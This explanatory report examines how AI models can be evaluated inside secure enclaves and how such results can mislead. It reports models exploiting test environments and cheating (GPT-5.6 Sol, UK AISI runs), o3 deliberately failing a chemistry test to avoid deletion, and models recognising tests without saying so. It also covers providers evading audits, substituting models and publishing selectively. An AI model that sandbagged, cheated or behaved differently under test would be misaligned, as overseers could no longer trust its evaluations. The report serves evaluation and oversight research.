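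The average also depends on the mix of subjects. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. This equal split makes it easy to report a score for each category, but it does not reflect how often users ask about each one. In the invented example, all 12 unsafe replies might concern weapons, and if the suite contained 100 requests about weapons, the model would have failed on 12% of them.

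Some grading rules may not suit the decision at hand. Under AILuminate's standard, graders judge medical, legal and financial replies by whether they give advice and include a disclaimer, regardless of whether the advice is true. This may be sensible for a general chatbot, but a regulator considering a model for hospitals would need a separate test of medical accuracy.

Most of AILuminate's named grades are relative. MLCommons divides a model's rate of unsafe replies by a reference rate taken from the two best-scoring small open models. A model with a rate of 1.2% would earn "Very Good" against a reference rate of 3%, but "Poor" against one of 0.3%. MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk.

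The enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model has to read them and may recognise that it is being tested. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. It adds that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that researchers are still working on how to measure this.

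### The case for keeping questions secret

Evaluators could publish their questions so that everyone can check them, but models can then learn the answers. Leading models had learned some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, whose problems came from public software projects. OpenAI now recommends privately written tests, and the international network's document also lists private questions as a way to reduce contamination.

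Publishing a test suite doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public for about 18 months before OpenAI reported its audit. Keeping a test suite secret is therefore reasonable if the evaluator replaces some of the scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

One replacement is a confidential review by a third organisation with the relevant expertise, as with hidden code. The reviewer's signed statement should give the suite's hash, the number of questions its staff read and the faults they found. A general endorsement would be less useful, since experts had also approved the original problems in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Each extra reader could leak the questions, so the evaluator has to keep the group small.

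The evaluator can also publish its sampling rules. Outsiders should learn who wrote the requests, which subjects, languages and kinds of users they cover, and how many are variants of one another. MLCommons publishes much of this for AILuminate, and it has released 10% of the practice set, or 1,200 prompts. Outsiders can use these examples to judge the style and difficulty of the secret prompts if they trust MLCommons' statement that both sets came from the same pool.

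Publishing the grader's error rates would let outsiders make the corrections described above. MLCommons keeps the details of its grader secret because a developer could otherwise use the grader as a filter and get a perfect score with an imperfect model. An evaluator can publish the rates of missed unsafe replies and false alarms without revealing those details. The evaluator should also give the number of human judgements behind each rate.

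The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends several of these steps to independent evaluators. They should define what they want to measure before they start, inspect individual questions by hand where possible, compare automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample, and report uncertainty. The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score. Its document does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The regulator could use the document as a list of questions for the evaluator, but not as a standard that the invented evaluation had met.

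The most thorough remedy is delayed release. When the evaluator retires a suite, it publishes the file and the salt, and anyone can confirm that they match the hash in the old record. Outsiders can then examine every question, rather than only the single items that an evaluator can open earlier through a Merkle tree. If the record also contains a hash of the replies and grades, the evaluator can release those too, and outsiders can look for replies that were graded too leniently or too harshly. Some requests about weapons will always be too dangerous to publish. The regulator would receive this evidence too late for its first decision, but it could approve the model for a limited period and make renewal depend on the release.

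## Why the same weights can produce different scores

Two evaluators can give the same questions to the same weights and get very different scores, because a model's replies also depend on how somebody runs it. Much of this depends on the harness, the software that passes questions to the model, keeps track of the conversation and connects the model to any tools. In the signed record, h(M) identifies the weights and h(AD) the questions. The hash of the audit code, h(AC), covers only some of the rest:

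| What affects the score | What h(AC) fixes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Instructions written in the audit code | Instructions that the developer's software adds |
| Harness | The evaluator's part | The developer's part |
| Tools | Which tools the model may use | How an outside service responds |
| Reasoning budget | A limit written in the code | A limit that somebody sets when starting the run |
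| Sampling | The degree of randomness | The random choices themselves |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per question | Earlier runs of the whole test |
| Scoring rule | A grading program in the enclave | People who grade the replies outside |

The developer's software is the largest gap. If this part of the harness cuts the reasoning short, the score changes but h(AC) does not. After the enclave has hashed the weights, the software might also round them to save memory. The record therefore needs separate hashes of the developer's software and any settings file.

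### Chance and repeated attempts

A language model usually picks each token partly at random. Evaluators can turn this randomness off, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that replies still vary, for example because of how a server groups requests. It recommends asking each question several times.

The number of attempts matters most for rare failures. If a model has probability *p* of giving an unsafe reply on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one in *k* attempts is

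1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose every request in the invented example had a 1.2% chance of getting an unsafe reply. A malicious user who tried a request ten times would have an 11.4% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. But if the model always failed on the same 12 requests and never on the others, repeating a request would not improve the user's chances. A single run can give 12 unsafe replies in either case, so the regulator cannot tell which case applies.

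### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and on the same day published a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write in its notes for later moves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

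| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. The model scored 34 points higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort.

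OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

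Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model performs with its developer's own features. It now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled. But comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%.

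If the parties had run both tests in an enclave, the two records would contain the same h(M) and h(AD). An outsider could tell from the other hashes that the software differed, but not which version had limited the model's performance.

### Three ways to count cheating

The scoring rule can matter just as much. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. METR detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

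| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates use the same data, and METR considers none of them robust. Ignoring the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR also believes the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

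An evaluator has to notice cheating before it can apply any of these rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate its published estimates of what models can do. The Decoder reports that in the institute's cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their 475 runs.

To review transcripts in a sealed evaluation, the evaluator would have to receive them or include a program in the audit code that flags suspicious ones. The parties should also specify the scoring rule in the signed plan, or have the enclave release the result under each rule.

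### Why a low score is weaker evidence

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Evaluators may reword the instructions, add tools or allow more reasoning. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a setup guide for OpenAI's own harness, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model that METR calls "railfree".

The International Network advises evaluators to explore with two to five questions, improve the prompts and settings on a separate 70% to 80% of the suite, and report results only on the rest. Tuning the settings on the reported questions could make the score overstate the model's ability.

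This takes many trial runs, which are awkward in a sealed evaluation because both parties have to approve the code. If every new prompt counts as new code, they have to approve each one. They could instead approve a program that accepts any prompt from the evaluator and limits only what leaves the enclave.

Let *S*(M, c) be the score of model M in configuration c. The model's full ability is its best score in any configuration:

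*S*<sub>max</sub>(M) = max<sub>c</sub> *S*(M, c)

Every honest result is a lower bound on this maximum, apart from sampling error and faults in the test. A high score on a dangerous skill shows that the model has the skill, but a model that scores low may still have it and not have displayed it in that configuration. Someone who had seen only Astra's 17.5% could not have known that the same model could score 99.9%.

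A hypothetical calculation shows how much elicitation matters. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a model without the skill has a 2% chance of scoring high.

| Chance that the test reveals the skill if the model has it | Chance of the skill after a high score | Chance of the skill after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 23% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

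Better elicitation hardly changes what the regulator learns from a high score, but it makes a low score far more reassuring. The signed record does not contain the probability in the first column. An attestation can prove that a configuration ran, but not that it was the strongest one available.

The evaluator has to search for stronger configurations itself, because the developer would benefit from a low score on a test of weapons knowledge.

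### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation is harder if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more safely than it would with real users.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI on this question in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that OpenAI's o3 model deliberately failed a chemistry test after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted. The collaboration also found that reasoning about being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). Some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may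 therefore have come from their recognising the test.

Newer models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 real conversations. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. They did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

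Evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite two studies on this. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that stated awareness had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests.

O'Brien reports that when UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. In a passage about GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by Forkast, Apollo warned that a fall in stated awareness of being tested could mean either that the model notices less or that evaluators can see less of what it notices.

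Measurements of stated awareness also depend on the scoring rule. Heidari and colleagues had a language model judge whether outputs from six open models showed awareness of a test. On a cautious scale from 0 to 3, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored zero. When they had the outputs rescored from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% of those from the two fully trained Olmo models scored above zero.

According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. An enclave would have signed the score even though the results were unreliable.

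### Whether an enclave makes a test easier to recognise

It is unclear whether sealing a test in an enclave makes it easier for the model to recognize as a test. The model processes text and cannot detect the encryption. But an enclave may lack the internet access, files and long user histories that a model has in ordinary use, and a model with tools might detect that these are missing.

The enclave probably makes little difference in simple question-and-answer tests, because the questions already look like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated the format of prompts from their context. After that separation, the best open model scored only 0.622 at telling tests from real use, and some models that had previously done well fell to about chance, which suggests that they had relied heavily on format. Leading commercial models may use other clues.

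Researchers could find out by running the same questions inside and outside an enclave and asking the model each time whether it was being tested. An enclave might help evaluators make tests more realistic, because a developer could supply real user conversations without showing them to the evaluator.

### Showing and varying the configuration

The parties can publish the full configuration, including the system prompt, tools, reasoning budget, sampling settings, safeguards, number of attempts and scoring rule. If the developer wants to keep its system prompt secret, it can publish a salted hash of it instead and let the evaluator read the text.

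Publishing the configuration doesn't show that it was a strong one, so the evaluator should control the settings that affect the model's ability. It should also report scores for several configurations, including weaker ones, and say how many it tried. A regulator could then see whether the score was still rising with more reasoning or more attempts when the evaluator stopped.

With deeper access, the evaluator could fine-tune the model inside the enclave by training it briefly on worked examples of the task. If a few examples raise a low score sharply, the model probably had most of the skill already, but long training might teach it something new. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the record should include hashes of the original weights, the training data and the resulting weights.

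The evaluator could also inspect the model's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal separating test prompts from ordinary ones in all six of their models, though the signal hardly matched what the models wrote. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a proposal by Pour Demain that would let an auditor record and alter this activity inside an enclave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

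Hua and colleagues knew how their model behaved with real users because they had trained it. An evaluator testing a secret model lacks that knowledge, and a strong adjustment can damage the model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, a strong adjustment made one model return empty replies, which a careless grader might count as safe. The evaluator should therefore report scores with and without the adjustment, and check that the adjusted model can still do ordinary tasks.

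## Whether the tested model is the one people use

However well the evaluator chooses the configuration, the signed record describes a file of weights in an enclave that has since shut down. The regulator's hospitals and schools would use a service that takes in questions and returns text, and an ordinary service gives its users no proof of which weights produced a reply. Only the developer's statement that h(M) belongs to its model X connects the record to the service. The connection can fail in four ways:

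- **Different weights.** The service runs another model, for every request or for some of them.
- **Related weights.** The service runs a compressed or fine-tuned version of the tested weights, which has a different hash.
- **Different surroundings.** The weights match, but the system prompt, filters or tools do not.
- **A lapsed match.** Everything matched on the day of the test, and the developer has since changed something.

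The tested model can differ from the one people use without anyone acting in bad faith. Developers often modify a model after outside evaluators have tested it and before customers receive it, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways for states to check each other's AI projects.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

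In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. A version of it reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta had optimised that version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download.

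LMArena, which runs the site, then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The entry's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena ranked the released version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

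Meta had partly disclosed the difference. In its launch text, also quoted by Willison, it attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and the entry's name contained the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions, but that Meta did not say that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

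An enclave would not have prevented this, because it would have signed a genuine score for the experimental weights along with their hash. But the released weights are public, so anyone could have hashed the download, seen that the hashes didn't match, and asked Meta to explain. Outsiders can't make this check on a secret model because they have no weights to download.

### One set of weights, two products

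Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are reportedly one model with different safeguards. If their weights are identical, both products have the same h(M), so a record that identifies only the weights cannot show which product it describes.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had tested the product with stricter filters. The filters might have stopped 100 unsafe replies and let 12 through, so a customer whose version had no filters could receive 112. Testing without filters would instead overstate what users of the filtered product can obtain. For example, a score from METR's "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol may not describe the public product.

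The record should therefore identify the product as well as the weights. The developer can add a salted hash of each filter, as it can for a secret system prompt, and list which filters each product uses. A regulator could then see when two products share weights but not filters. Tools are harder to record this way because web search results change from day to day.

### Proving where a compressed model came from

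Developers often serve a quantized model, in which they have rounded each weight to fewer bits to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues include a preparation protocol that links the rounded file M<sub>q</sub> to the original M:

1. The developer checks a new enclave and sends it the encrypted M, as in the audit protocol.
2. The enclave decrypts M and rounds the weights to produce M<sub>q</sub>.
3. It hashes both files and obtains an attestation, written *A*<sub>M → Mq</sub>, that contains both hashes.
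4. It sends M<sub>q</sub> back to the developer in encrypted form, publishes the attestation in a transparency log and shuts down.

The attestation shows that a known program produced M<sub>q</sub> from M, but separate evidence is needed to show that the two models behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a developer could have M<sub>q</sub> audited, serve M, and use the attestation to convince others that the audit is a valid approximation. In a test of dangerous abilities, the audit could also understate what M can do, because rounding tends to make a model less capable and users would get the original.

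In the prototype's MMLU tests, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model on a GPU scored 58.9%. The difference in precision may not explain the whole gap, because the two runs also differed in context length, hardware and the software that ran the model. The 51.4% score also includes, as wrong answers, replies that the grading program could not read, and excluding them raises it to 57.4%. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since the same 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside the enclave.

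Schnabl and colleagues also compared different degrees of rounding outside the enclave, using the same prompts and settings. Among readable replies, the 4-bit model answered 56.2% correctly and the 8-bit model 57.5%. The 4-bit model gave 12 toxic replies out of 500, and the 8-bit model gave 11. Rounding from 8 bits to 4 had little effect on these averages, but 500 prompts are too few to reveal a small change in rare failures. An evaluator could get better evidence by giving both versions the same questions and reporting how many replies were graded differently.

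Schnabl and colleagues say the preparation step could also cover fine-tuning. A proof of origin is less useful in that case, because brief training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Scher and Thiergart propose secure audit trails that would show whether one model derives from another through only a small number of changes, and suggest limiting how far a model may change between evaluation and release. Such a limit would apply to the weights, but a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a lot.

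### An enclave that checks the weights before serving them

A developer can close more of the gaps by running the service itself in an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues describe how this would work:

1. The serving enclave downloads the audit attestation from the transparency log, along with the preparation attestation if there is one. It includes what it has downloaded in its own attestation report.
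2. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, as before.
3. The enclave hashes the weights and compares the result with the hash in the audit record. If they differ, it shuts down.
4. The user checks the enclave's report and encrypts a prompt *p* that only this enclave can read.
5. The enclave runs the model in a sandbox and obtains a reply *x*.
6. It sends the user the reply with a new attestation, *A*<sub>M, p → x, R</sub>, which contains the hash of the weights, the prompt, the reply and the audit result R.

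The user has evidence that the audited weights produced this reply. If the reply is dangerous, the user can show the attestation to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something, and the developer cannot plausibly claim that another model produced it. However, the enclave has to take the audit result, R, from a signed source. If the audit attestation omits R, as in the published pseudocode, every reply could carry a false result.

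Someone who uses such a service has better evidence than an outsider reading an old record, because the user writes the prompt and an attestation that contains it cannot predate the question. A regulator can open an account and make the same check at any time, which also shows whether the served model still matches the audited one. When the developer updates the weights, their hash no longer matches and the enclave rejects them until someone has audited the new version. A developer that updates its model weekly would have to repeat the audit each week or serve the new version without this proof.

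The hash comparison in step 3 covers only the weights, so ruling out differences in prompts and filters takes extra work. Nobody between the user and the enclave can alter an encrypted prompt, but software inside the enclave can add instructions to it. Users can trust what surrounds the model if that software is public or if the enclave also compares the hashes of the system prompt and filters with those in the record. The proof does not cover tools that run outside the enclave.

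### What attested serving costs and who offers it

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the cost on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

| | Without enclave | With enclave | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 simultaneous requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
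| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 simultaneous requests | 971 | 943 | 3% |

A commercial service handles many requests at once and charges by the token, so the last row matters most to the provider. A 3% loss is too small to make cost a good reason to refuse. But this test used a small model on one chip, and a leading model needs many chips that constantly exchange data. Pour Demain's run of the much larger GLM-5.1 took about a third longer with enclave protections, mostly because of its recording tool. The slowdown for a leading model serving millions of users is probably between these figures, but neither experiment measured it.

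The design by Schnabl and colleagues starts a fresh enclave for each user's session so that nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Copying their small model into the enclave took up to two minutes, so a provider with many users would have to keep prepared enclaves waiting or share one enclave between users and erase the data between sessions.

The hardware is easy to rent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists enclave products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Duddu and He write that the major cloud companies now readily offer enclaves with GPU support. Companies such as Tinfoil also host models in enclaves. But each developer still has to decide whether to serve its secret model on this hardware and let users check the hash.

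A service that advertises confidential computing may not let users verify which program is handling their data, a check that Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat as optional. Without it, the enclave may still keep a user's conversation private, but the user has to trust the model's owner about what is running.

A purely mathematical proof would avoid the need to trust a chip. Duddu and He cite reports that running language models privately with cryptography alone takes hundreds of seconds per token, which is too slow for an ordinary chat service.

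### Comparing a service with a reference model

If the provider offers no attestation, an outsider can still send prompts to the public service and compare the replies with those of a reference model. Suppose the regulator repeated the original test this way, with 1,000 similar requests. By a standard test at the 5% level, it would need about 24 unsafe replies, twice the original 12, to conclude that the rate had changed. An increase from 12 to 20 could easily be chance. Even a clear change would not show whether the weights or the filters were responsible.

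More sensitive methods look at the wording of the replies. Cai and colleagues tested several of them in 2025 and found serious weaknesses:

- They trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its quantized version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.
- They tried model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. When the provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantized model, the test flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest provider.
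- They compared the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. This worked better, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities and the auditor needs the original weights.

A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, and it resembles Volkswagen's emissions software.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply from a service among replies that the auditor generates with the reference model. If the service runs the reference model, every rank should be equally likely.

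Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, argue that such tests must allow for the many legitimate ways of running a model. They score each reply by how surprising it is to the claimed model:

*z* = Σ( *s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub> ) / √( Σ *σ*<sub>t</sub>² )

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the surprise at token *t*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. *H*<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise at that point under the model's own probabilities, and *σ*<sub>t</sub>² is the variance of the surprise. If an honest provider changes the randomness setting, the scores of all replies shift together. The auditor therefore adjusts one setting until the scores centre on zero, then counts replies with *z* above 3. A substitute model tends to produce more of these outliers. In the trials, the auditor raised an alarm when the number of outliers in 200 replies exceeded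 a threshold of 5 to 8, depending on the model and the type of request.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints (connections to a provider's model) that appeared to serve two public models honestly. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. They then simulated providers that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. For a service claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, 200 requests gave these chances of detection:

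| Model that answered 10% of requests | Short replies | Long replies, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

In the bottom right case, detection never rose above 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests were diverted. This failure matters because a developer could easily replace a new release with the one before it. Some quantized endpoints also passed the test, while one endpoint that added its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79% to 99% of audits. The method comes from a company preprint, and nobody has yet shown how it performs against a provider that knows about it.

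*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that doesn't need access to the model's weights. The auditor asks a service for random numbers or strings and compares the answers with those from a trusted endpoint. This works because each model's attempts at randomness are skewed in a characteristic way. When a provider diverted 30% of requests to another model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude pairs of models that the method could not separate well enough.

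IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in rounding and low-level software. A flag can therefore mean that two providers run the same model differently, so a regulator should ask for an explanation before accusing anyone of fraud.

### A study of unofficial resellers

Substitution seems to happen in practice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell access themselves. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services, using a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions.

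Of the 24 endpoints, 11 did not match the model they advertised, and another 3 matched only loosely. Two services that sold GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled trial with known models, the fingerprinting method missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, so these errors alone are unlikely to explain the mismatches. The study does not show that developers substitute models on their own services, and the three resellers were not a random sample.

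At all three resellers, the service sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model's fingerprint, though only loosely at one. But it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause. This should worry the regulator in the example, because a fingerprint may identify the model correctly even when the service performs far worse than the one an evaluator tested.

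Providers can also fake fingerprints. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports that a provider can fine-tune a weak model to evade this kind of audit.

### Who could hold a reference copy of secret weights

An auditor can download the weights of a public model and make its own reference to compare the service against. If the model is secret, the developer has the only copy and also runs the service the auditor wants to check. A regulator or evaluator could keep a second copy, but few developers would accept the risk of theft.

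The parties could instead reopen the tested weights in an enclave, which would confirm that their hash equals h(M) in the old record. The enclave could then answer prompts as a trusted endpoint for IRIS, or score replies the regulator had collected from the public service and release only the number of outliers. Mei and colleagues needed two to eight minutes on one GPU to score 200 replies with models of about 30 billion weights, so regular checks would be practical for models of that size. No one outside would see the weights. The check would again depend on the hardware, but the developer would not have to move its whole service into enclaves.

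An easier option is for the enclave to record the model's replies to a separate set of prompts during the original evaluation. The evaluator could later send the same prompts to the public service. Each prompt is useful only once, because the developer sees it as soon as the evaluator sends it.

Both methods compare the service with the tested model under known settings. If the product has filters that the enclave did not run, the replies will differ even when the weights are the same, so the parties should include the filters in the reference.

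### Copies outside the service

Attested serving shows a user which model answered, but it cannot show what the developer's other machines are running or whether those models have passed an audit. The company may run a newer version for its own staff, sell an unfiltered one to selected customers or supply a special one to a government, and none of these would appear in the public service's attestations.

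This hardly matters to a hospital that uses only the attested service, but it matters a great deal to a government worried about a rival state's secret systems, or about a company using an untested model for research or cyberattacks.

Scher and Thiergart consider how states could check such claims by one another. To show that the evaluated and deployed models are the same, they propose comparing hashes of the weights and code from enclaves in both settings. In November 2024, they rated this method's feasibility as medium and expected it to take one to four years. They described the technology as close to ready for use, but doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-funded state. The physical attacks published since then support that doubt.

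To check all of a state's or company's uses of a model, inspectors would have to know about every running copy and confirm that each operates under the agreed safeguards. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to do this is to keep the weights in a small number of monitored data centres, secure enough to stop even the developer's own staff from taking a copy. They also discuss encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can use them, and running a small but essential part of every model at a central site, though they consider the second idea speculative.

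These measures apply to models that inspectors already know about. To find undeclared models, Scher and Thiergart turn to older methods, including whistleblowers, staff interviews, leaks and spies. They rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, since neither needs new technology. Governments might also notice the economic effects of a powerful, widely used system, but a model that only writes code for its developer's next model could leave few signs outside the company. A regulator could require the developer to sign a list of every version it runs, including internal ones. Inspectors would still be relying on the developer's word, but employees would have a specific statement to contradict if the list were false.

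## How the two parties could certify a misleading result

A developer and an evaluator who agree to mislead outsiders can do so with a genuine attestation report. They choose the weights, the questions, the code and when to sign, and the enclave processes whatever they load. They could, for example, pick an easy test, which takes no technical skill, whereas forging a report would require a chip's signing key.

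Designers of sealed evaluations have mostly focused on threats other than collusion between the two parties. Schnabl and colleagues defend against people who tamper with the network and people with physical or privileged access to the machine. They do not list an auditor and a model provider who work together among the adversaries, although the regulator in their design agrees on the questions beforehand and could object to an easy test. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the parties also choose who receives the result, so a run can end without anyone else hearing of it.

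### Misleading results on genuine records

| Form | What happens | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Easy suite under a serious name | The evaluator fills a test of "severe misuse" with crude requests that almost any model refuses | The evaluator |
| Shared questions | The evaluator shows the developer the questions, and the developer trains the model on them | Both |
| Specially prepared model | The developer submits more cautious weights than those it serves, and states that they are its model X | The developer |
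| Selective release | The parties run the test many times and publish only the best record | Both, or one that refuses to sign the others |

In every case the signatures are valid and the hashes match the files. If the evaluator opens 50 random items, the regulator in the invented example might recognise a crude test, but it could not tell whether the developer had seen the questions before.

The parties may produce a misleading result without ever discussing it. An evaluator that hopes for another contract can guess which questions the developer would prefer, and can persuade itself that a mild test is fair. The developer can prepare a special model for the test on its own, because the evaluator never sees the weights. Meta, for example, entered an experimental version of Maverick on a public leaderboard without help from an evaluator.

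### Selective release in numbers

Suppose the true rate of unsafe replies in the invented example is 2.0%. A run with 1,000 fresh requests then produces 20 unsafe replies on average, but luck moves the count up or down. If *X* is the count in one run, the expected lowest count in *N* independent runs is

E[lowest] = Σ P( *X* > *k* )<sup>N</sup>, summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

| Runs | Expected lowest count | Rate on the published record | Chance that at least one run shows 12 or fewer |
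|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 2.0% | 4% |
| 5 | 15.0 | 1.5% | 17% |
| 10 | 13.5 | 1.3% | 32% |
| 20 | 12.2 | 1.2% | 54% |
| 50 | 10.8 | 1.1% | 85% |

With 20 runs, the best record is expected to show about 1.2%, the same figure as in the invented example. The chip really ran that test and the model gave those replies. Each run used different requests, so each has its own h(AD), and readers can't tell from the published record that the other 19 runs took place.

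Selective release also makes the confidence interval unreliable. A count of 11 or fewer gives a 95% interval that lies entirely below 2.0%. This happens about 2% of the time when the parties do one run and publish it, but about 34% of the time when they publish the best of 20 runs.

If the parties published all 20 runs, the regulator could add them up to get about 400 unsafe replies to 20,000 requests, and the interval would run from 1.8% to 2.2%.

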